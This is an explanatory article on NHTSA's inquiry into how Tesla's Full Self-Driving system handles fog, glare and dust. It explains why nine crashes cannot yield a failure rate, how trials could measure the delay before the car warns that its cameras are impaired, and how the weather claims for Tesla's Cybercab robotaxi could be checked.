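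In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the density of the fog where Tesla knows it (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, how long it takes to recognise the others and alert the driver, and how often it gives false alarms or fails to give an alert. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

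Much of Tesla's reply to the allegation is confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire response, so no public version exists. Publicly, Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If this means that the software uses the camera's raw readings, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not detail where the sensor was saturated. In its letter, NHTSA also quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether it is accurate.

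Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September only for the question about changes meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. Digital Trends' October overview, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the case.

Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that Tesla began releasing version 15 of the software to a first group of users on 21 November. Tesla says the release upgrades every part of an end-to-end driving network, with a new vision encoder and better speed handling in bad weather. The nine crashes involved earlier versions, so they can't show how often version 15 fails.

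### Why nine crashes give no rate

To turn the nine crashes into a rate, NHTSA would need to know how far cars drove in poor visibility with FSD engaged. Suppose they drove 5 billion kilometres with FSD engaged, 0.5 per cent of it in fog, glare or dust severe enough to matter (both figures are invented). That makes 25 million kilometres, or one crash every 2.8 million kilometres. If the share were 0.1 per cent, it would be one every 560,000 kilometres.

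The number of cars cannot be used in place of the distance driven. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, but Musk put the number of paying FSD customers at 1.7 million in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Some of those customers are outside the United States, and some rarely drive in fog.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for the distance driven in each mode for every month since July 2024. This would be a large improvement, but NHTSA did not ask for a breakdown by weather, so investigators would still have to estimate the share driven in poor visibility. The distances would also not cover the period of the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023.

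The count of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla submitted its report of the fatal crash about seven months after it happened, so recent months may look safer than they were. *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), NHTSA's list of consumer complaints attached to the upgraded case, is empty, so it adds no crashes to the count.

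Larger counts have the same problem. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. The record could mean that the systems got worse, that people used them more, or that reporting improved.

Even a correct crash rate could understate how often the system misses obstacles, because supervising drivers can prevent crashes. If they prevented 99 of every 100 crashes that the system would otherwise have caused, nine crashes would correspond to about 900 failures. Testers can't compare a trial-based prediction of missed obstacles with crash reports unless they also know how often drivers step in.

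### Testing whether a car notices that its cameras are impaired

Late warnings are hard to study on the road because they seldom lead to a crash. If a car drives into fog at 100 km/h and takes five seconds to detect that its cameras are impaired, it travels 139 metres in that time. With one obstacle every 1,000 kilometres, the car would meet an obstacle during only about one in 7,200 of these delays. A trial can measure the delay on every run, even with no obstacle in the car's path.

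To measure the warning delay, testers need to establish when the cameras became impaired without relying on the car's own judgement. They can place dummies at known distances beside the track and record when the detector stops finding those at the distance required for the car's speed. The delay is the time from that moment until the car gives a warning. Some runs should begin in clear air and enter fog abruptly, and others should have fog that thickens slowly, because software that looks for sudden changes may miss a gradual one. Runs in clear air and light mist show how often the car warns needlessly.

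At 100 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to react needs about 120 metres to stop on the wet road assumed earlier, so an alert one second before impact comes far too late to prevent it.

The nine crashes are also a reason to test more than rain and fog. A visibility meter in a hall can show clear air while a lamp dazzles the camera, so a trial that records only visibility would list a miss caused by glare as a miss in clear weather. Testers should also record how much light reaches the lens and from what angle. Dust needs separate runs because its particles differ from fog droplets in size and colour, and because it sticks to the lens. The case provides less evidence about ordinary rain, because NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can clear and gives rain and wipers as an example.

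### Weather claims for driverless taxis

A driverless car cannot hand over control when its cameras fail, so its operator must decide in advance which weather it may drive in. Tesla's guide for emergency services lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the Cybercab robotaxi's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*, which cites the news site Electrek. Tesla began charging for Cybercab rides in Austin in September 2026.

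That list is the manufacturer's description of where the car may operate, not a test result. "Moderate fog" is also too vague to check. At 23 metres, the camera retains 71 per cent of the contrast in fog when visibility is 200 metres, and 25 per cent when it is 50 metres. An outside tester would need the operator's visibility limit in metres.

NHTSA's inquiry into the Cybercab concerns how Tesla established that a car without pedals or a steering wheel complies with federal vehicle standards, so it is not an independent check of the weather claim. Tesla has also asked the agency to keep its whole answer confidential.

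If an operator published a visibility limit, outsiders could check part of the claim without access to the car's sensor data. They could compare the times and places of rides with readings from nearby weather stations to see whether the cars kept driving when visibility fell below the limit. They would still need a trial or a road check with an independent reference to find out whether the cars detect pedestrians when visibility is just above the limit.
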